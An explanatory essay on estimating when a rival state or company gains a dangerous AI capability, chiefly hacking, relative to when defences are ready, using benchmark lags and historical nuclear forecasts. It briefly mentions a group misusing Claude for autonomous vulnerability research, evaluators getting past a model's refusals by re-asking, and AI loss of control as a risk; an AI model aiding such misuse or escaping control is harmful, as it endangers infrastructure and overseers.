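# Assessing the risk that a rival builds advanced AI before defences are ready

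## What the risk is and who assesses it

Governments and AI companies plan for the possibility that a rival will gain a dangerous AI capability before defences against it are in place. A *rival* is a state or company that has the money, staff and computing power to build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) and whose choices the assessor does not control. The term implies no blame. The US and Chinese governments assess each other in this way, and companies assess their competitors. The *defences* are patched software, new cryptography, vaccines and drugs, well-guarded model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model), and methods for keeping AI systems under human control.

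Two dates decide how exposed the assessor is. Call R the date on which the rival has the capability, and D the date on which the relevant defences are ready. The *exposure window* is the time from R to D, or zero if the defences come first:

exposure window = max(0, D − R)

If a rival can find software flaws at expert level from March, and the operators of a power grid finish patching in November, the window of exposure is eight months. If the operators had finished in February, there would be no window for this capability, even if the rival were far ahead in others.

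Nobody knows in advance when the rival will build advanced AI or when defences will be ready, and this uncertainty adds risk. Suppose defences will be ready in June, and the rival is equally likely to build advanced AI in March or September. The rival's average date is also June, so the gap between the average dates is zero. But there is a 50% chance that the rival succeeds in March, three months before defences are ready, so the expected period of exposure is six weeks. An assessor who compares only best guesses will tend to understate the exposure.

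### The vocabulary of risk

A burglary illustrates the other terms. A household has a common make of lock on its front door, and thieves in the town have just learned to open it. *Likelihood* is the chance of a break-in over a stated period, say one in twenty over a year. *Impact* is the loss if it happens, say £10,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of £500 a year. This is the *inherent risk*, the risk before the household does anything to reduce it. A better lock that cuts the chance to one in a hundred leaves an expected loss of £100 a year, the *residual risk*. If the locksmith cannot come for four weeks, those weeks are the *exposure window*, during which the household still faces the higher risk and has an expected loss of about £38.

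Suppose a house has a broken front lock, and someone also leaves a back window open. The window's *absolute risk* combines the chance that a thief gets in through it with the harm that would result. Its *marginal risk* is how much it adds to the existing danger, which is little because a thief can already walk through the front door. The distinction matters a lot in AI, because a company can release a dangerous model and correctly point out that the marginal risk is small when other companies' models can already do the same harm. Marginal risk can also change even if the thing itself doesn't. If a locksmith replaces the front lock, the open window's marginal risk rises because it is now the easiest way in.

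Likelihood is harder to estimate for AI than in the burglary example. Police forces have burglary statistics, but no one has a record of how often rivals with expert-level hacking models attack power grids. Assessors have to judge the likelihood from a rival's capability and intent, and two careful assessors can disagree widely.

### From a slogan to a case

"They win the race" is too vague to assess because it has no date, capability or victim. It becomes a case once the assessor specifies who the rival is, what it will be able to do, by what route it gets there, which defence is missing, and what harm follows. The main routes are developing the capability itself, downloading an *open-weight model* (one whose trained parameters anyone may run and modify), training its own model on the outputs of someone else's, and stealing the weights. The route matters mainly for R, because a thief can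 have the capability on the day of the theft, while a developer starting from scratch needs chips, staff and time.

The table sets out two example cases from 2026. In June the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. According to Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026), experts were concerned that it might match Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, at spotting security flaws. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a jump in hacking ability that endangers Chinese infrastructure. The table's entries for the missing defence and the harm are illustrative interpretations, because neither source states them in full.

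| | Assessed from Washington | Assessed from Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Zhipu AI, and a Chinese state that could use its model | Anthropic and OpenAI, and a US government that could use theirs |
| Capability | Finding software flaws about as well as Mythos | Finding flaws in bulk and linking them into an attack |
| Route | Own development, followed by open-weight release | Own development |
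| Missing defence | Patches for the flaws such a model can find | The same, in China's critical information infrastructure |
| Harm | Intrusions by China or by anyone who downloads the model | Disruption of essential services |

Setting out a case this way shows what is still unknown. If the report about GLM-5.2 is right, R has already passed and there is no point in forecasting it further. The open questions would then be how many exploitable flaws remain in American systems and how fast their owners can fix them. If the report is wrong, testing the model would show that, but no comparable test exists for a claim about who is winning.

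### Moving targets and fixed ones

The flaw-finding case concerns one level of ability, while much of the public argument about rivals concerns the lead in AI as a whole. The two need separate treatment. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the first a fixed-capability target and the second a frontier target. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A *frontier target* is the best model in existence at any moment, so it changes as better models appear.

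Training the best model of the day takes more computing power each time, which keeps the number of contenders small, but repeating what somebody else has already achieved quickly gets cheaper. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

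For a fixed capability, the assessor should therefore assume that the rival will reach it and that others will follow, and should focus on estimating when. Toner's term *adaptation buffer* applies here. It means the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The evidence comes from testing models on the specific task. For a frontier target, the assessor asks who leads and by how much, and that question remains open whatever date is reached. The evidence is about chips, data centres and training runs. The harm is also harder to specify, since nobody has yet seen the capability. At the extreme, it is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others.

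The choice of target also changes which countermeasures make sense. Toner points out that export controls on chips cannot stop someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but are a much more realistic way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. The danger of garage bioweapons is therefore a poor justification for chip controls, because it comes from a fixed level of capability, while the controls are better suited to limiting who can build at the frontier.

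Confusing a rival's distance from the frontier with its progress towards a fixed capability also produces bad estimates. "Seven months behind" describes distance from the frontier, usually averaged over many tests, and the average can hide strength in a particular skill. GLM-5.2 reportedly trailed the leader in general ability but matched it at the one skill that mattered for infrastructure. The same confusion can make a lead seem more important than it is. Armed forces need years to absorb AI, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, so a lead of a few months means little militarily. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told the publication that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better operational data. A side can reach that fixed level of capability without ever leading.

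Some people object that the frontier is what counts even for misuse, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with last year's. Toner grants that this will work to some extent in some cases. It depends on the defenders using the newer model. For example, a water company that has not updated its control software in ten years gets no protection from a better model in a San Francisco laboratory.

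### Use, spread and loss of control

A rival's capability can cause harm in three ways, and an assessor who treats them as one will misjudge how likely each one is.

The rival may use the capability deliberately, for example to break into networks or fight a war. The likelihood of such use depends on the rival's intentions and on what it expects in return. States hold many weapons they do not use, so having the capability and using it need separate estimates.

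The capability may instead spread from the rival to others. This risk depends on the rival's release policy and security, and hardly at all on its intentions towards the assessor. Martin summarises one such case from an Anthropic threat report of September 2026, in which a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to run an "autonomous vulnerability research program". The group, which included two people whom the company identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. The ability had passed from an American company to a handful of people on the other side of the rivalry without either government having to decide anything.

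Rivals have the most reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of advanced AI, because spread threatens both sides. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. It is hard to imagine a similar protocol against deliberate use by the two governments.

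Lastly, the rival may lose control of its own system. This requires no hostility, so a friendly country with careless engineers would pose the same danger. The risk depends on how well the rival tests and contains its models, which outsiders can seldom see. Toner also separates this case from misuse because she is much less confident that societies could adapt to it. They have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in bad hands, but none of living with machines more capable than people. The assessor may therefore have an estimate for date R but no credible estimate for date D.

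Officials and analysts sometimes divide the problem differently. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that "there isn't one AI threat, there's a whole portfolio". She includes influence operations and hacking, the theft or copying of American models, and the race to military applications. She is right that one strategy has to cover them all. But theft is one way a rival can gain the capability it then uses for hacking, so an assessment that treats the two as separate threats may count the same harm twice.

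### The American assessors

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defence authorisation act, assigns a version of this assessment to the Pentagon. It became law on 18 December 2025 and required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must co-chair the committee, and its members must include the second-ranking officers of the services. It must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must give Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

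Most of its duties concern the Pentagon's own adoption of advanced AI, but two concern rivals. The members must assess the direction of adversaries' AI development "across various time horizons", including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They must also analyse the threat from adversaries' use of such systems and develop "counter-artificial intelligence strategies" against it. These duties cover both when a rival might build advanced AI and the defences against it, but Congress did not ask the members to compare the two.

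It also did not define AGI. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier draft of the act defined it as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", but lawmakers dropped the definition. The committee can now choose its own threshold. If it doesn't, its report will be hard to check afterwards because no one will be able to tell whether an adversary has reached AGI.

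Little is known about what the committee has done so far. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material, as of 30 June 2026, to show whether the Pentagon had set it up on time or whether it had met. News coverage since then does not appear to have reported a meeting either. This is weak evidence of inaction, because the law does not oblige the department to announce these steps. The committee's limited resources are a better reason for doubt. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own, and Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates who can write a report but cannot settle a policy dispute. The Pentagon's leaders had also taken a position on part of the question before any committee could advise them. Kraus reports that in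 their AI strategy of January 2026, they said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not reliably do what their makers intend.

The most useful outline of what the committee could answer came from outside it. On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, sent the Secretary of Defense a list of questions, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked how well the department can predict what Chinese models will do before their release, what its current estimate of the gap is, and what information would make that estimate more precise. He also asked whether it could detect a secret data centre from power use, cooling or the movement of chips, and how Chinese developers' security practices compare with American ones. Another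 question was whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one side a lasting lead, which is a clear example of a frontier question. Banks said he was asking because the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community the year before.

Other American bodies are working on related questions. An amendment proposed in the House in June 2026 would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the Pentagon (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the steering committee's deadline. Its members commissioned a report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).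 These areas mostly concern capabilities and harms, and none is specifically about a rival. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

The only regular report in this field is the Annual Threat Assessment, which the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) released in March. The assessment calls China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and says that China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. It also mentions the use of AI for targeting in recent conflicts and calls it essential that humans keep control of the machines. It does not estimate when China might reach any particular capability, or which American defences would be missing at that point, partly because it deals mainly with threats over the next year.

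The short section on quantum computing that follows comes closer to making a proper case. It identifies a capability (a quantum computer able to break current encryption), a defence still under way (quantum-resistant encryption) and a harm (exposure of financial, medical and government data), and it describes the timing as unclear. The paper could have treated AI the same way, at least for hacking.

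### The view from Beijing

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and secret police agency. On 13 September 2026, he published a signed article in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the national internet regulator (Stan, 2026, *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*). The article opens by calling AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chen had already written in April about military AI as a front in that rivalry, according to *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (MLex, 2026).

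The September article lists six risks, which the financial news site 金融界 carried in Chinese in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). Chen puts political security first, warning that hostile forces could use cheap, mass-produced rumours and deepfakes against the Communist Party's rule. He puts hacking second and cites the two American models as evidence. The others are espionage and data leaks, a technological imbalance that he blames on foreign controls, strain on the way China governs its society, and a change in the nature of warfare, for which he cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

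Chen's hacking claim deserves the same scrutiny as Washington's claims about China. He cites what the models can do and does not allege that anyone has used them against his country. He also leaves out China's own offensive hacking, which his ministry is well placed to know about. Western governments share his concern. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin reports record numbers of discovered vulnerabilities since then, but no matching rise in attacks. So both Chinese and Western assessments have good evidence of the capability but little evidence so far of harm.

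Chen's list differs from the American assessment in ways that show how much depends on who is writing. AI-made propaganda is Beijing's first risk. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that in Washington it was prominent at the 2024 threat hearing but had almost disappeared by 2026. Such propaganda had not become rarer, but the administration had changed, and the new one had been closing down government work on disinformation. Chen's fourth risk is more awkward for American assessors, because Beijing counts the export controls that Washington uses to delay China as a danger in themselves. An American assessor who counts only the months gained by the controls leaves out how China sees them.

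The two governments sound more alike on loss of control. A day after Chen's article came out, the Cyberspace Administration of China released a new version of its AI governance framework, which focuses on autonomous agents and robots and names loss of control as a core risk. The framework is non-binding guidance.

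## Estimating when the rival will have the capability

Evaluators could check the report that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Mythos at spotting security flaws. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, published the model's results on two hacking tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks for turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks, against 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. It solved 39% of a set of hard hacking puzzles, against 66% for Mythos. Neither test measures exactly the skill in question, and the first gives the model the flaw. But a model that far behind Mythos at using flaws probably doesn't match it at finding them.

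CAISI also looked for the older American model that GLM-5.2 most resembled. At hacking, this was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The four months between them are a *capability lag*, the time another developer needs to reach a level of measured performance after the leader has reached it. To estimate R, the rival's arrival date, an assessor can add the lag to the date the leader reached that level. Lags published in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about eight months, and the assessor's choice among them can determine whether the estimate shows any exposure window at all.

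### How to measure a lag

The evaluator first chooses tasks. To assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each model then attempts the tasks with the same supporting software and the same budget of *tokens*, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Small details of the setup can affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied.

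The scores then have to go on a common scale. Raw percentages depend on how hard the tests were, and few models have taken all of them. CAISI solves this with *item response theory*, a method from the design of human exams, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

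p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The chance of success is 50% if ability equals difficulty and 73% if ability is one unit higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

This works even when two models have never taken the same test, if a third model has taken both. Say model A solves 90% of an easy test, model B solves 50% of a hard one, and model C solves 80% of the easy test and 20% of the hard one. On the easy test, A's odds of success are 9 to 1 and C's are 4 to 1, so A's odds are 2.25 times C's. On the hard test, B's odds are 1 to 1 and C's are 1 to 4, so B's odds are four times C's. B's odds on any given task are therefore about 1.8 times A's (4 divided by 2.25), which makes B the stronger model despite its lower percentage. On CAISI's scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds, so B is 100 points ahead.

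On that scale, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260. These scores imply that on a task DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

The method gives each model a single number, so it works badly for models with uneven skills, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 ranked first among models for the quality of the web pages they build, ahead of every American competitor. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%.

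Finally, the evaluator converts points into time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that level 93 days earlier, so the lag was about three months. CAISI matches models in the same way, but it also draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models and compares the two lines. The lines reduce the effect of any single release, but using them means assuming that both countries improve steadily.

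### The figures and why they differ

Several other measurements use similar methods. The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many tests into one index of general ability. It has a separate index for hacking, which Barry used in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has concentrated on hacking, publishing *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) in July and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) in December.

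| Evaluator and month (2026) | Models behind the frontier | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
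| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |
| UK AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | About 4 to 5 months |

The choice of tasks explains much of the spread. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%, which is too close to the maximum to show which model is ahead. On PortBench, where the model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer who picks the tests can therefore make a lag look short. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American leaders, while CAISI's put it eight months behind.

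PortBench is also private, which matters because developers can train models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public test of software engineering, close to the 79% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6. On PortBench it scored 42%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. Part of the difference could come from the kind of work involved, but we would also expect it if public tests overstate some models' abilities. Private tests therefore deserve more weight in a forecast of what a rival can do with unfamiliar systems.

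Rivals tend to lag further behind on long operations than on short tasks. UK AISI tested models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw, and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks and nearly seven on the network. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just the ability to keep to a long plan. The narrow-task lag suits an assessor worried about undergraduates using a flaw-finding assistant, while the longer lag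 better suits one worried about an unaided attack on a power grid.

Studies can also be confusing because some compare countries and others compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons were nearly equivalent in 2026 because the best open-weight models were Chinese. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot and Zhipu stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag would jump even though China was no less capable.

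Even with the tests and models settled, the lag depends on which day counts as the arrival. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available through Moonshot's online service on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and 93 by Raschka's count in December, though the model hadn't changed. A lag measured up to the present day grows daily until the next release and then drops. For R, the October date is the most useful of the three if the concern is Moonshot or the Chinese state, and the November date if the concern is people who download the model.

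Estimates of the lag are also statistically noisy, which headlines usually leave out. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that interval is below the score of GPT-5, which was eight months old when Kimi K2.6 came out, and the top is above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after it. The interval is therefore consistent with a lag of eight months or none. This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, since an error in estimating a test's difficulty shifts many models' scores together. But it suggests that the change in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, from three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026, doesn't mean much.

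A month of lag also means a larger gap in ability when progress is fast. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain eight points on Epoch's index between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November. Anthropic made this eight-point gain in about ten weeks. A three-month lag at the end of 2026 could therefore leave a rival further behind in ability than a six-month lag did a year earlier.

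### Kimi K3 and its successor

After Kimi K3 was released on 16 July, careful observers disagreed widely about how much it had narrowed America's AI lead over China. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the gap at four months or more, with a median guess of six. He thought Kimi K3 would probably do better on benchmarks than in practice. Raschka's method gives a gap of 95 days.

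*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports the more cautious reading, at least for hacking. The British and American institutes gave models 41 flaws in Chrome's engine and asked them to build attacks. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On The Last Ones, a multi-step test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, and they based their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 on the Chrome test alone.

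Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which the averages don't show. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so in April, three months earlier. The best closed models succeed in six or seven attempts out of ten, so Kimi K3 was less reliable. But an attacker who can make ten attempts may need only one success, provided the failures don't alert anybody. An assessor has to decide in advance whether "has the capability" means succeeding once or succeeding reliably. In this case, counting a single success brings R forward to July.

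In December, UK AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, and judged the two models' performance comparable. The lag is four months if measured from June to October, or five if measured to the release of the weights in November, so UK AISI concluded that it had "broadly held" since July. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the attack on one of the networks in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, because three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

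### The dispute over CAISI's tests

A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* criticised CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro because two of the widest gaps were on benchmarks that CAISI had built itself, PortBench and a set of hacking puzzles called CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public tests, which would explain the gaps, but a less charitable reading is that the US government found American models to be best at tests that only it could run. The commenter wouldn't have been surprised if a Chinese evaluator had reached the opposite conclusion, since an evaluator can easily overlook bugs that hold back some models more than others.

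CAISI does not appear to have replied to this directly, but its reports contain part of an answer. Its staff committed to the benchmarks before they saw the results. They also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test, which makes a faulty installation less likely. The hacking puzzles come from a platform at Arizona State University, and CAISI describes the benchmark as public. One of the widest gaps was on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning benchmark created by the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

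The British results give the best independent check. In UK AISI's network simulation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind, close to CAISI's figure of eight. On UK AISI's narrow tasks, the gap was only five months. Britain is an American ally, so these results won't persuade everyone in Beijing, but they make it hard to explain the eight-month gap as an artefact of one agency's private tests.

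A better objection is that the figure depends on how CAISI weights the fields. It weights all five equally, and in May its only test of abstract reasoning was ARC-AGI-2. The July report on GLM-5.2 has no abstract-reasoning test and implies an overall lag of six months. Some of the apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six may come from the change of tests.

The test conditions may also favour American models. CAISI and UK AISI limit the tokens a model can use, and Mowshowitz reports that Kimi K3 typically uses many more than its American competitors. A state trying to break into a network wouldn't stop at that limit. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to get the most out of them. CAISI also tested the American models' capabilities with the companies' system-level safeguards switched off, but didn't remove the refusals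 trained into the Chinese models. This probably made little difference to the hacking results, because GLM-5.2 never refused to build an attack in ten test cases, and UK AISI got round DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

Most of these problems make the rival look further behind than it is. An assessor who uses CAISI's figures for hacking should treat them as the upper part of the range of estimates for the rival's lag.

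### What no test of public models can show

All these measurements compare models that outsiders can use. Developers finish their models before they release them, and may never release the most dangerous version. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot, by its own account, measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The company presumably still has the stronger version. If so, UK AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 understates what Moonshot could do, and what the Chinese government could do if it asked for that version.

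American companies hold models back too, so the effect on the lag could go either way. Let L be the lag between public releases. Let V be the time the leader keeps its model private, and U the time the rival keeps its own private. Then

true lag = L + V − U

If the public lag is four months, and the American company waits two months before release while the Chinese company waits one, the true lag is five months. If the waiting times are swapped, the true lag is three months. Outsiders seldom know either waiting time. Of the two, only the rival's affects the date R. An assessor who counts from the leader's public release should add the public lag, L, and subtract the rival's delay, U. A long delay by the leader, V, gives its government more warning, provided that the company tells it.

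Secret programmes are harder to account for. A military laboratory that trained a model on classified hacking operations would not submit it to UK AISI, and the lag between commercial models would not reflect it. China's smaller share of the world's AI chips limits how many large projects it can run alongside the commercial ones. But a laboratory could add specialised training to an open-weight model, which takes much less computing power than building a frontier model from scratch. A date estimated from the commercial lag is therefore closer to the latest plausible date than to a central estimate.

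Past scores also give little warning of a sudden jump. After models began to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI built Zero Energy, a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while both of the newer Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Someone who followed only the success rate would have seen it jump from zero to 100%, and a rival's progress can look just as sudden from outside. Partial scores, such as the number of steps completed, give somewhat better warning.

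A rival's lag also cannot show whether it has already reached a particular capability. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each, although it was six to seven months behind in hacking.

### From a lag to a range of dates

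Extrapolating from past lags is unreliable because the lag changes with individual releases, and a few data points will fit almost any trend. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, extrapolated the lag between open and closed models in a post titled *Prediction: A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that date, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

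A past lag used without an extended trend can also mislead. Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a hacking lag of six to ten months. An assessor who added that lag to April 2026, when Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, would have expected the rival to do the same between October 2026 and February 2027. Kimi K3 managed its single success in July 2026. The estimate was therefore at least three months too late for an assessor who cared about one success in ten, though perhaps not for one who cared about reliable success.

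Zero Energy illustrates a better procedure. The estimate concerns one fixed capability, breaking into that network without human help. GPT-6 Astra, which has this capability, was on the market by 23 October 2026. The hacking lags measured since July are mostly between four and seven months, which puts the rival's public release between late February and late May 2027. The three-month lag between Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 extends the range back to late January, and the ten-month lag at the top of the 2025 range extends it to late August. The rival could have the model weeks or months before releasing it, so the range should start before the end of 2026. It should also run past August, because breaking into hardened networks may be a bigger step than earlier ones, and tighter chip controls could slow Chinese developers in a way that past lags do not reflect.

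An assessor might summarise this as a 10% chance that a Chinese developer has the capability by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of March 2027 and 90% by the end of September 2027. These percentages are judgements, and another careful assessor could put the 50% date two months earlier or later. They are still more useful than "five months behind", because assessors can compare them with the date when defences will be ready and correct them as events unfold.

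Suppose that at the end of March 2027 the assessor is sure that no Chinese developer has the capability. This rules out the earlier dates, which held half the original probability. Of the remaining 50 percentage points, 40 fall before the end of September, so the chance of arrival by then is 80%. In practice, the assessor would know only that no public Chinese model had passed the test. The assessor should therefore keep some probability on the earlier dates, because a developer may already have such a model and not have released it.

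## What earlier races show about such estimates

Governments have been forecasting their rivals' weapons since the 1940s, and declassified files now let us compare some of those forecasts with what happened. American officials feared a German atomic bomb that never came, then expected the first Soviet bomb almost four years later than it arrived. They thought the Soviet Union had dozens of times more long-range missiles than it did, and they underestimated the size of its biological weapons programme. The race to match Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 is a fifth case, with much better measurements.

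### The German bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned in a memo to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. The American bombs were due a year later. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes the memo and points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German work. Compton assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew and might have started sooner. The planned defence was an American bomb that would deter the German one, so his warning implied that the United States would be exposed for about a year.

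He was right about what German scientists knew. But around the time the Americans moved from research to building a bomb, the Germans decided that the effort was too great for a country at war and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept a modest reactor project going. Fear of a German bomb helped push the American project into production, which Compton also wanted for his own laboratory.

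The Allies took almost three years to correct the mistake fully. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no significant progress, because its agents could all too easily follow the movements of the leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of large factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wrote in January 1944 that he could not accept this conclusion as final. Reports that the Germans had enough raw material and their scientists' early interest in the problem still needed explaining.

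Better evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe. They searched laboratories, read captured papers, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Years later he called the papers found at Strasbourg "irrefutable documentary evidence", as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. But Wellerstein reports that Goudsmit wanted further confirmation at the time, and that Groves was apparently not convinced until the Allies had seized Germany's materials and scientists in the spring of 1945.

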